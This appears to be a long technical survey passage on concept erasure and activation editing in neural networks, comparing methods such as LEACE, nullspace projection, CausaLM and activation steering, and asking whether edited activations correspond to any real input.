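The second number is now always zero, as it should be, but the first number, which recorded the bicycle, has changed too. LEACE has to change it because a classifier using only K can predict C with 90% accuracy. To make linear classifiers fail, the edit must also remove the part of K that C predicts, which is 0.8C.

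For a photograph with both a car and a bicycle, erasing the car changes the activation from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0) and lowers the score by 1.6, from 2 to 0.4. Moving the activation twice as far in the same direction flips the car from present to absent and lowers the score by 3.2. The conditional contrast, ConExp, is also 3.2, because the average score is 1.6 for photographs with a car and −1.6 for those without one.

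This agreement holds whenever the score is a weighted sum of the activation, because any edit that makes the two groups' average activations equal also makes their average scores equal. Such an edit must shift the two groups' average scores relative to each other by exactly ConExp, whatever produced the contrast. LEACE does this by lowering the scores of photographs with a car by 1.6 and raising the others by 1.6.

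Other edits of the same photograph give other answers:

| Edit | Edited activation | Score | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the car classifier's direction once | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Flip along the car classifier's direction | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nullspace projection, run to the end | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Flip along LEACE's direction | (−0.6, −1) | −1.2 | 3.2 |

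The two edits with no effect use a classifier that separates cars from no cars by the second number alone, so its direction is (0, 1). Removing that direction once gives the concept-occluding baseline of Schrouff and colleagues, and the flip moves twice as far along it. Both edits leave the bicycle unchanged because the second number records the car perfectly. If that number were noisy, the best linear classifier would also put some weight on the bicycle, and flipping along its direction would change the score. Nullspace projection removes the same direction first, then removes K as well because K still predicts C.

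*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with verbs. Suppose a language model has one axis for whether a verb is singular or plural and another for which verb it is, and suppose that "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the number axis is the right edit, but the number can still be inferred from the identity of the verb. This edit would therefore fail a test that requires zero remaining information, and only an edit that also deleted the verb's identity would pass. When a concept is correlated with something else, no edit can both make the concept unreadable and leave everything else alone.

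### The same activations with different causes

The true effect of the car in the photographs depends on why cars and bicycles occur together. If they occur together because city streets contain both, removing the car leaves the bicycle in place. The counterfactual activation is (1, −1) and the score is still 2, so the effect of the car is 0.

The same numbers could instead describe patients, where C is light sensitivity and K is headache. Light sensitivity causes headache, so K takes the value of C in 90% of patients. Setting C to +1 gives an average score of 1.6, and setting it to −1 gives an average of −1.6, so the total effect of light sensitivity is 3.2. Its direct effect is still 0 because the score depends only on the headache.

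The network, the activations and their frequencies are identical in the two cases, so every edit in the table gives the same figure for both. LEACE's 1.6 is wrong in both. Flipping along LEACE's direction gives the right average effect for the patients, but it also gives an effect for the cars, where there is none. Flipping along the classifier's direction gives the right answer for the cars but not the total effect for the patients. A larger sample of activations would not help the analyst choose between these answers, because the choice requires knowing something about how the inputs were generated.

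Even for the patients, the figure of 3.2 is right only on average. The score can be 2 or −2, so changing one patient's light sensitivity must change it by 4, by 0 or by −4. The flip reports a change of 3.2 for every patient with light sensitivity, which is not the effect for any of them. It gets there through the activation (−0.6, −1), which no patient in the example has. (Whether real networks have inputs that produce their edited activations is a separate question.)

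### What else an edit removes

Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance which dimensions encode which properties. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the features they remove may only correlate with the property they study. For instance, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical function. They controlled for this problem by restoring the true labels and retraining the final step.

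The control worked well for named-entity labels, which mark names of things such as people and places. Removing 133 directions lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.00% to 83.14%, and restoring the labels raised it to 96.06%. For dependency labels, nullspace projection removed 738 of the 768 directions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy from 7.05% to only 73.78%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the edit also removed unrelated features. When BERT had to guess hidden words, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the activation has. Accuracy was 4.67% after both the targeted and the random edit, so we can't learn anything about dependency labels in particular from that experiment.

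A successful recovery is weaker evidence than it appears, however. In the car example, LEACE leaves K − 0.8C. If the analyst now gives C back and retrains the final step, the network can compute

2(K − 0.8C) + 1.6C = 2K

and the original score returns exactly. Recovery is complete even though the score never depended on the car. The control with random directions would not raise the alarm either, because in a wide activation a random direction hardly touches K. Both controls can succeed while the damage is entirely to a correlated feature.

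Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for each of several concepts in language models, including verb number and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Setting aside information about the concept itself, the component along this direction contained on average 23% as much information about the next word as the whole activation did. So even an edit confined to one direction can remove much more than the concept.

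### A concept that erasing misses

Erasing a concept C can also have zero effect when the true effect of C is large. Suppose the activation is (s, sC), where s is +1 or −1 at random, independently of C. The network multiplies the two numbers, and since s² = 1, its output is C.

Inputs with C = 1 produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and inputs with C = −1 produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can do better than guessing. LEACE therefore changes nothing and nullspace projection stops before its first step, so the measured effect is 0. But changing C from −1 to 1 in the input changes the output from −1 to 1, so the true effect is 2.

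*LEACE* makes the general point that if no classifier of a certain kind can predict a concept from the activations, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that this kind of classifier is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are expressive enough if only a linear step remains after the edit, but they may not be when nonlinear layers follow, as in the sign example, where the final step is a multiplication.

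Nonlinear erasure is the natural remedy, but it is much harder. Researchers have built erasers that work against one family of nonlinear classifiers, but these do not work well against others. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that removing a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without severely damaging the activation is intractable in general, because a network could in principle store the concept in encrypted form.

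Information can also matter after linear erasure in more ordinary ways. In one experiment in the same paper, a classifier predicts people's occupations from BERT's activations for short biographies. Before any edit, the typical gap in its accuracy between women and men was 0.198. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised it to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those activations. One likely reason is that LEACE makes the average activations for women and men equal across all biographies, but not within each occupation.

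### Erased does not mean absent

In the car example, a street without a car has C = −1. Erasing sets the second number to 0, halfway between the values for a car and no car. The result resembles a photograph in which something hides the place where a car might be, rather than a photograph of an empty street, because the network can also record that there is no car.

With balanced groups and a score that is a weighted sum, this halves the effect, from 3.2 for the corresponding flip to 1.6 for LEACE. With unbalanced groups there is no such simple relation. Suppose the activation is the single number C, the output is also C, and 90% of inputs have C = 1 while the rest have C = −1. LEACE replaces every activation with the overall average, 0.8. Erasing then changes the output by 0.2 for the common inputs and by 1.8 for the rare ones, whereas flipping C changes it by 2 for every input. The measured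 importance of the concept for an input therefore depends on how common that input's value of C is in the data used to fit the eraser.

Grammatical number, like gender, cannot be absent. An English noun is singular or plural, and erasing its number gives an activation between the two that corresponds to no noun. If the later layers respond smoothly, the output may also lie between the outputs for the singular and plural forms. If they switch sharply at some threshold, the output depends on which side of it the edited activation falls.

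### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested how well various edits work as intended. They took sentences from Wikipedia of the form "the boy with the keys locks the door", hid the verb, and checked whether BERT preferred "locks" to "lock". BERT chose the correct form 98.62% of the time. The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and should have left the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged.

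To evaluate the edits, Canby and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the two grammatical numbers from BERT's unedited activations. They trained these classifiers on different sentences from those used to construct the edits, and sampled the sentences so that the two numbers were independent. Otherwise, a classifier could have learned to predict the number of "keys" partly from the number of "boy".

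Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target. After a flip from singular to plural, it is the probability that the judge assigns to plural. After a removal, the judge should be undecided, and for a concept with two values

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability of singular. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the judge's prediction for the other noun, on a scale where 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and should not get credit for it.

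The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
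| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection, but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. The nonlinear methods train a small neural network to predict the subject's grammatical number, then look for a small change to the activation that flips the prediction. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal makes the concept as hard as possible for a linear classifier to predict.

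No method was both complete and selective. Stronger edits generally changed the target more thoroughly but also did more damage to the other noun. The nonlinear flips were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This fits the idea that the earlier layers encode number partly in a nonlinear way. If they do, linear erasure would miss some of it.

AlterRep and nullspace projection produce very different results even though they use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because one method flips a concept and the other removes it. Flipping the number of "boy" has a natural counterpart in the input, "boys", so the flipped activation can resemble one that BERT and the judges have processed before. Removing the number has no natural counterpart, so the judges have never processed an activation of that kind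 and may respond to it unpredictably.

If this explanation is right, the low completeness of removal is partly due to the judges. A completeness of 0.33 means that the judge still typically assigns a probability of about 83% to either singular or plural, but this need not mean that the activation still contains usable information. The target of 50% is also demanding. About 70% of the subjects are singular, and a judge that always assigned singular a 70% probability would give a completeness of 0.6. Canby and colleagues defend the target by arguing that BERT is not retrained after the edit and so has no opportunity to learn such a default. This is a reasonable reply if the goal is to interpret BERT's output, since BERT's later layers receive the same unfamiliar activations as the judges.

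The results cover one small model, one task and one non-target property. They favour flipping over removal as a way of changing what a network represents, and at most settings AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. But a reliable edit may still give a poor estimate of a causal effect. For example, a perfectly selective flip of light sensitivity would leave the headache unchanged, and so miss all of the total effect.

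### Whether the network uses the information

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses a property, which is a more modest aim than estimating the effect of a change in the input. Across the six properties they studied, how well a classifier could read a property was almost unrelated to how much damage removing it did. Six properties are few, but the result suggests that probing alone could not have answered their question.

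In the car example, the score does not use the number that records the car, yet LEACE changes the score by 1.6. This change shows that the score depends on something from which the car is linearly predictable. Sometimes that is what an analyst wants to know. Someone who worries that a hiring model discriminates through stand-ins for gender will not be reassured that the model ignores the word "she". An edit that also removes whatever correlates with gender targets the right information for that purpose, although its result still can't distinguish a stand-in from a harmless correlate.

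Concluding from a result of zero that the model doesn't use a property is harder to justify. The result supports this conclusion only if the edit removed every form of the property that the remaining layers could use. Linear erasure does not guarantee that, as the sign example shows.

Guerner and colleagues report a related view from work on causal abstraction, which relates a network's internal computation to a simpler causal description. In this view, nullspace projection tests whether a model uses a concept but doesn't show how. They propose setting the concept to a chosen value. They keep the part of the activation outside the concept direction and take the part along it from other contexts where the concept has the desired value. In their causal graph, the preceding text influences both parts, and the intervention removes its influence on the concept.

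This worked for the number of English verbs. After the edit, GPT-2 and Llama 2 gave a higher probability to the verb form with the chosen number nearly as often as they had to the correct form before it. The approach failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2. It allows for a shared cause, but it depends on having found the right direction. It also treats the concept as a separate random influence on the activation, which Guerner and colleagues concede departs from how these networks normally work.

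### Controlling for confounders by name

Another response is to specify in advance what the edit must preserve. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) does this by training a second version of BERT. Its running example is a sentiment classifier for political commentary. The analyst wants to know the effect of adjectives, but writers choose adjectives partly according to the politician they are writing about, so the politician is a confounder.

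The second BERT continues with its two original training tasks, which are to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Two classifiers are attached to it. One predicts the politician's political orientation, and the other predicts whether a hidden word is an adjective. BERT's training then minimizes

L = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(politician) − λ L(adjectives)

where each L on the right is the error on one task. Because of the minus sign, BERT changes in whatever way makes adjectives harder to detect, while the adjective classifier keeps trying to detect them. The weight λ sets how strongly BERT favours forgetting adjectives over the other tasks. Feder and colleagues then compare the sentiment predictions of a model built on the original BERT with those of a model built on the second BERT.

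In principle this solves the problem with the cars. If the analyst names the bicycle as the concept to keep, the ideal activation is (K, 0), and the estimated effect of the car is 0. This fits Feder and colleagues' definition, which requires that two texts that differ only in the concept get the same representation. But the training objective is slightly different. It penalizes any remaining ability to detect the concept, and as long as the bicycle is readable, the car can be predicted with 90% accuracy. The term for keeping K and the term for forgetting C therefore conflict, and the outcome depends on λ.

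The analyst also needs a causal graph to decide which concepts to keep. Keeping a confounder is correct, but keeping a mediator, such as the headache that light sensitivity causes, removes part of the total effect. The method does not protect confounders that nobody has named. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that methods that make no assumptions about the world tend to find arbitrary correlations.

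CausaLM also differs from a test of the original network because it compares two models, the second of which is a BERT that has been through additional training. Elazar and colleagues preferred to edit activations because they wanted to study the model they already had. CausaLM's estimate takes the absolute change in the predicted probabilities for each text and averages these changes, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel, and differences that arise only from the extra training count towards the effect.

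The quantity Feder and colleagues want to estimate also differs slightly from CaCE, which they describe as the effect of changing a concept's value, such as changing a person's hair in a picture from blond to black. They want the effect of the concept's existence, so they imagine a process that writes texts as if the concept had never existed. This makes sense for adjectives, which a writer can leave out, but for gender it is again unclear what a text without the concept would be.

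They chose to edit representations because generating realistic counterfactual texts was too difficult in 2020. That reason is much weaker now that language models can rewrite a text on request, a method Gat and colleagues use.

### Edited activations as Pearl's counterfactuals

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, argue that an edited activation can be a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Their method replaces one value of a concept with another, so it doesn't need an absent state. For the gender of the person in a text, it works as follows:

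1. Split the activation into a part x∥, which contains the directions correlated with gender, and the remaining part x⊥, from which no linear classifier can predict gender.
2. Using only texts about women, fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥. Do the same for texts about men.
3. To change a text from a woman to a man, keep its x⊥ and replace its x∥ with the prediction of the regression for men.

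To connect this with Pearl, Lemberger and Saillenfest define a structural causal model. Gender has its own independent noise and no causes among the other variables. It influences x∥ but not x⊥, x⊥ also influences x∥, and the prediction depends on both parts. They also assume that the activations for each gender follow a normal distribution. Abduction then recovers x⊥ from the original text, action changes the gender, and the average of the possible values of x∥ is exactly what the regression predicts.

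The derivation is correct for this graph, but the graph contains no common cause of gender and anything else that affects the prediction, so there is no confounding, and CaCE as a total effect equals ConExp. Using this graph amounts to assuming that whatever is linearly correlated with the concept is a consequence of it. Applying the three steps to the photograph with a car and a bicycle gives the activation (−0.6, −1) and a change of 3.2, the same as the flip along LEACE's direction. This change matches the average effect if C is light sensitivity and K is the headache it causes, but for cars and bicycles that merely share a street, all of the 3.2 is error.

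Lemberger and Saillenfest also compared their edits with real changes to texts. They built short texts about people's moods from templates, so that a program could change the gender by swapping names and pronouns. A classifier predicted one of five moods, and they measured the size of an effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the five probabilities. They trained the classifier either on balanced data or on data in which 80% of the joyful texts, but 20% of the others, were about women. The test texts were balanced in both cases.

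| Training data | True effect of changing gender | Estimate from edited activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender correlated with mood | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |

With correlated training data, the estimate was about a quarter too high. The classifier also predicted the same mood for the edited activation and the text that was actually changed 72% of the time, compared with 83% for balanced data. This would be expected if the edit for gender also altered some of the information about mood, but the experiment does not establish that as the cause.

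With balanced data, the estimate misses almost the entire effect, perhaps partly because the measure ignores the direction of each change in prediction. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" can shift predictions in different directions in different texts because of the particular names, even if the classifier doesn't generally treat women and men differently. The regression can't reproduce such shifts because it reflects only what texts about each gender have in common. The estimate of 0.013 may therefore describe the classifier's general bias fairly well, but it is a poor estimate of how much its predictions change when the gender in a text changes.

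Lemberger and Saillenfest found that, with correlated training data, estimates for individual texts were much better when they excluded the worst cases. In the best-matching 66% of texts, the correlation between estimated and true effects was above 0.75. But they chose those texts by comparing the prediction from each edited activation with the prediction from the true counterfactual, which an analyst who has only the edited activations cannot do.

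## Whether any input produces the edited activation

Lemberger and Saillenfest could check their edited activations against real texts because a program had written both versions of each text. An analyst who edits the activation of an ordinary photograph has no second photograph to check against, and one may not exist. A preimage of an activation is an input that produces it. If the edited activation has a preimage, we can inspect that input to see whether the concept has changed. Otherwise, the remaining layers compute a score from numbers they would never receive in normal use.

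In an appendix, Schrouff and colleagues consider the flip, which replaces an activation with its mirror image across the concept classifier's boundary. They warn that there may be no input that produces the flipped activation, and that such an input, if it exists, may not be a good approximation of the intervention do(C = c). In their experiments, they found an input that looked identical to the original and produced the flipped activation. This reversed the concept classifier's output but did not change the model's prediction.

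Schrouff and colleagues report that last observation in a single sentence, without giving the dataset, number of images or search method. They could find a preimage for flipped activations where they looked, which is evidence that such inputs can exist, but not of how common they are.

Suppose the concept is "car", and a photograph that looks the same as the original, car included, produces the flipped activation. The change in output from the flip then equals the difference between the network's outputs for the two photographs, so it measures the effect of an invisible change in the pixels, not the effect of removing a car. A network without randomness must give the same output for the lookalike as for the flipped activation, so when the prediction for the lookalike is unchanged, the flip can't have changed the prediction either.

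Despite the lookalike, the flip could still give the correct effect. Several inputs can share an activation, so a photograph of the same street without the car might also produce the flipped activation. Finding a preimage is no evidence that it does, and we would still need that photograph to check.

### When a preimage exists

Many networks pass a layer's output through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Activations taken after a ReLU therefore have no negative entries, but subtracting a multiple of the concept direction can easily create some. In the earlier example, occluding the concept turned (5, 1) into (3.2, −1.4), and flipping it gave (1.4, −3.8). If the original activation came from a ReLU, no input could produce either result. Editing the activation just before the ReLU avoids this problem.

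Another obstacle is the width of the layer. If a layer has more numbers than the input, the activations of all possible inputs form a thin surface in a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and almost every point lies off the surface. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) gives the sizes of the layers in Caffenet, an image classifier. Its input has 154,587 numbers and its second convolutional layer has 186,624, so no input produces most of the conceivable activations at that layer. A late layer, FC7, has only 4,096.

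Digital images of a given size are also finite in number. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which allows 256^30,000 different images. This number has more than 72,000 digits, but activations can vary continuously, so images still produce almost none of the possible activations.

Preimages are plentiful when a layer is much narrower than its input. For example, a linear layer that turns 30,000 pixel values into 100 numbers leaves at least 29,900 independent directions in which the pixels can change without affecting the activation. Adding any of these changes to one preimage gives another, as long as the pixel values stay within their range.

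### How small the change can be

The BARS images of red and green bars measure 100 by 100 pixels, so each is a list of 30,000 values. Suppose a single linear layer processes such an image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and we want to move the activation by a distance of 2. How much the image must change depends on the layer's singular values. Each singular value is the distance the activation moves in one direction of activation space when the image moves one unit in the matching direction of pixel space.

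If the layer can move the activation in every direction and its smallest singular value is 10, the image has to move by at most

2 / 10 = 0.2

This is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, it comes to

0.2 / √30,000 ≈ 0.00115

per value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is about 0.3 of one grey level, which nobody could see. Even with a smallest singular value of 1, the change would be only about 3 levels. The more pixels an image has, the less each of them needs to change.

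Image files store grey levels as whole numbers, so if every value needs to change by 0.3, ordinary rounding returns the original image. Random rounding can instead give each value a 30% chance of moving by a full level and otherwise leave it unchanged. The picture still looks the same, and the average change is the intended 0.3. If the layer has 100 outputs and all its singular values are 10, the randomness displaces the activation by about 0.18, compared with the intended movement of 2. Rounding therefore makes it very unlikely that any image produces exactly the edited activation, but some images still come close.

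### Images that match another image's activation

The calculation covers a single linear layer, so for a deep network it only makes invisible preimages plausible. Sabour and colleagues tested the idea with a more demanding target than a flip. Given a source image and an unrelated guide image, they searched for a picture that looks like the source but has the guide's activation at a chosen layer. The search minimizes the distance between the two activations while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit of its original value, usually 10 levels out of 255. In one example, an altered picture of a car produced almost the same activation as a picture of a dog.

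The table gives the distance between the altered image's activation and the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source's activation and the guide's.

| Largest change per pixel value | FC7 | FC7, random weights | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 10 levels | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 25 levels | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The match was much closer at the late layer than at the early one. The search also worked on an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that its success is due at least partly to the network's structure rather than to what the network has learned.

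Sabour and colleagues tried 100 random pairs at FC7 with a limit of 10 levels. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's label. By two statistical measures, the altered images' activations fitted in among those of natural images close to the guide. Checking only whether an activation is typical would therefore not reveal that the picture shows something else.

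The linear calculation doesn't fully explain these results. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the search never got the distance below 80% of its original value. The method also failed on some low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. We therefore can't assume that every network has preimages with invisible changes, particularly small networks trained on simple pictures.

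*One Image Many Outputs*, a variant of the attack in *Mimic and Fool* (2019), starts every search from the same picture. The resulting images look very similar to that picture, but each produces nearly the same activation as a different target image. Images close to a single photograph can therefore nearly produce many unrelated activations.

The search can also start from noise. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random images until their activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. When people sorted the metamers into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on those from the late layers of ten standard vision networks, and many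 of the images looked like noise to them. The networks recognized the metamers as well as they recognized the original photographs.

A photograph of a dog, an altered photograph of a car and a patch of noise can therefore all produce nearly the same activation in a late layer. If inputs this varied can produce an edited activation, that activation does not correspond to any single input.

One response is to count only natural images as preimages. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes a tension between two earlier findings, that the early layers of image classifiers are largely invertible and that tiny amounts of noise can change what a network computes from an image. It suggests that the two may be compatible because noise that does this is very unlikely to occur in natural images. If only natural images count, the lookalike that Schrouff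 and colleagues found might not qualify, and the flipped activation might have no preimage at all.

Another response is to change the network. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after small alterations chosen to cause the most error. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized the metamers of such networks more often than those of networks trained without it, but less often than natural images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) obtained recognizable, natural-looking images from late layers by matching the activations of several networks at once. Late-layer metamers made with only one network remained unrecognizable.

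This suggests a test for flipped concepts. If a preimage shows a street without the car, a second network with its own car classifier should detect the difference. Invisible changes transfer less well. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified an average of 54% of the altered images, but usually didn't give them the guide's label.

In all these experiments, the target was the activation of a real image, so the researchers knew that at least one input produces it. A flipped activation may not have such an input, and the short report by Schrouff and colleagues is the only direct observation here about flips.

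### Prompts that match a steered activation

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The smallest possible change to a text is to replace, add or remove one token, so text has no equivalent of changing an image by a third of a grey level.

The architecture of these models is not what limits the activations they can produce. Many of them consist of blocks of the form

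g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN, or layer normalization, rescales its input to a fixed length before further adjustments. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that such a block can produce any output y if its input can be any list of numbers. Because LN(x) has a bounded length and f is continuous, f(LN(x)) is also bounded. To reach y, we need an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side is a continuous function that maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every such function maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the input we need. But a prompt can't supply every list of numbers, because it can only combine tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

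*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines which activations prompts can produce. It studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector λv to the activation at every token. Except for the sign of λ, this is the concept-forgetting edit applied along the whole text. The vector is usually the average activation for texts with some property minus the average for texts without it.

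They prove that if training started from random weights, then with probability one no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the ordinary activation of another. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.

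Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so it cannot be zero for all weights. For each pair of prompts, the weights that give an exact match form a set with zero volume. Prompts are countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, and so are pairs of prompts, so all these sets together still have zero volume. Randomly chosen weights therefore almost surely avoid every exact match. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

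The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but computers store activations with limited precision. Mishra and colleagues also tested one model with its weights rounded to four bits, and the results followed the same pattern.

In their persona experiments, they steered three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B) towards an "evil" persona while each answered ten questions. They tried to reconstruct a prompt from the steered activations using SipIt, an algorithm from earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt searches the whole vocabulary for a token that reproduces the activation at the first position, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model.

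They then accepted the token with the closest activation at each position, even though it did not match. In most cases this returned the original prompt. For example, one question was how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. The steered Llama model recommended sabotaging anyone who stood in the way, but the closest prompt was the original question, word for word. Without steering, the model answered that question with advice about setting clear goals and developing skills.

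### Why an exact match is the wrong test

Because there are only countably many prompts, almost any tiny change to an activation also produces one that no prompt can match exactly. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would normally be enough, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a negligible edit from one that puts the model into a state unlike any it normally enters. The same problem arises with images, where rounding makes exact matches unlikely but allows very close ones.

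SipIt's failure at the first token is also less informative than it may seem. The activation at the first position depends on only one token, so it has no more candidates than the vocabulary has tokens. Steering adds only λv at that position, so the distance between the steered and original activations is exactly the length of λv. The algorithm also assumes that the new prompt has as many tokens as the old one, so it did not search longer prompts, such as one that first asks the model to play a villain.

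The more useful question is whether some prompt comes close enough to a steered activation to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. There are too few short prompts to come close to every point in activation space. Suppose an activation has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. To have a prompt within half the ball's radius of every point in a ball, we would need at least 2^2000, or about 10^602, prompts. There are only 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. There are 10^1000 prompts of 200 tokens, so counting alone cannot determine whether long prompts come close to every point. Nor can it determine whether any prompt comes close to the particular points that steering produces.

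Ordinary distance between activations also does not reliably predict behaviour. The original question about careers was the closest prompt to the steered activations, yet it produced a very different answer. A small change in the activations can affect the output more than a large one if the later layers are more sensitive to its direction.

### Harmless and harmful departures

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when an unnatural activation misleads the analyst. They call an edited activation divergent if it falls outside the range of activations that the model produces for ordinary inputs.

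A simple proof shows how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of one class consist of two numbers and fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation lies at (r, 0), on the right-hand edge, and another at (0, r), on the top edge. An edit that keeps the first number of one and takes the second number from the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

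which puts it outside the disc, although natural activations contain each of the two numbers separately. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging numbers in this way eventually leaves the natural range for nearly every shape, the exception being a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the car example, flipping (1, 1) to (−0.6, −1) also produced an activation that no photograph in the example has.

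In experiments on language models, edited activations diverged from natural ones with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes an activation by a small number of active features), and exchanging learned directions between inputs. For each method, the difference between edited and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations.

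An edit can give the right effect even if no input produces the edited activation. For example, if the next step of the network only adds two numbers, the activations (3, 1) and (10, −6) have the same effect, even if only the first comes from a real input. Using the second would mislead only someone who wanted to know what each number contributes to the sum. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged.

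To show how a departure can be harmful, Grant and colleagues construct a small network whose activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄. Three units process them:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this difference to the activations of class B.

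| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited from (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited from (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B activations into A. But in the first case the whole score comes from unit 3, which the edit switches on and which is inactive for every natural activation. An analyst who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude from this case that the network normally uses the difference between the averages to recognize A.

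Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, another number from the context can favour a third class, C. After the edit, the network chooses C when this number exceeds 0.75, but with natural activations it never chooses C when the number is below 1. An analyst who tested the edit only with values below 0.75 would not notice the change.

One safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the apparent success disappears. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. However, this point is also the average of the two natural A activations, and the network does not assign it to A. Staying between natural activations therefore does not guarantee a realistic result either.

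### Keeping edits close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the edit to stay close to natural activations. They work with methods that learn which directions encode a variable and then exchange the activation along those directions between two inputs. For each edited activation, they collect natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, and take their average, h_CL. They then add a penalty to the training objective:

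L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where ĥ is the edited activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty is small when they are close together and point in the same direction.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the edits less likely to change the model's answers as intended. Grant and colleagues also trained the edit with the penalty alone, in a synthetic task with ten classes. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time with either training method. Edits trained with the penalty also worked better on classes from a part of the task not used in training.

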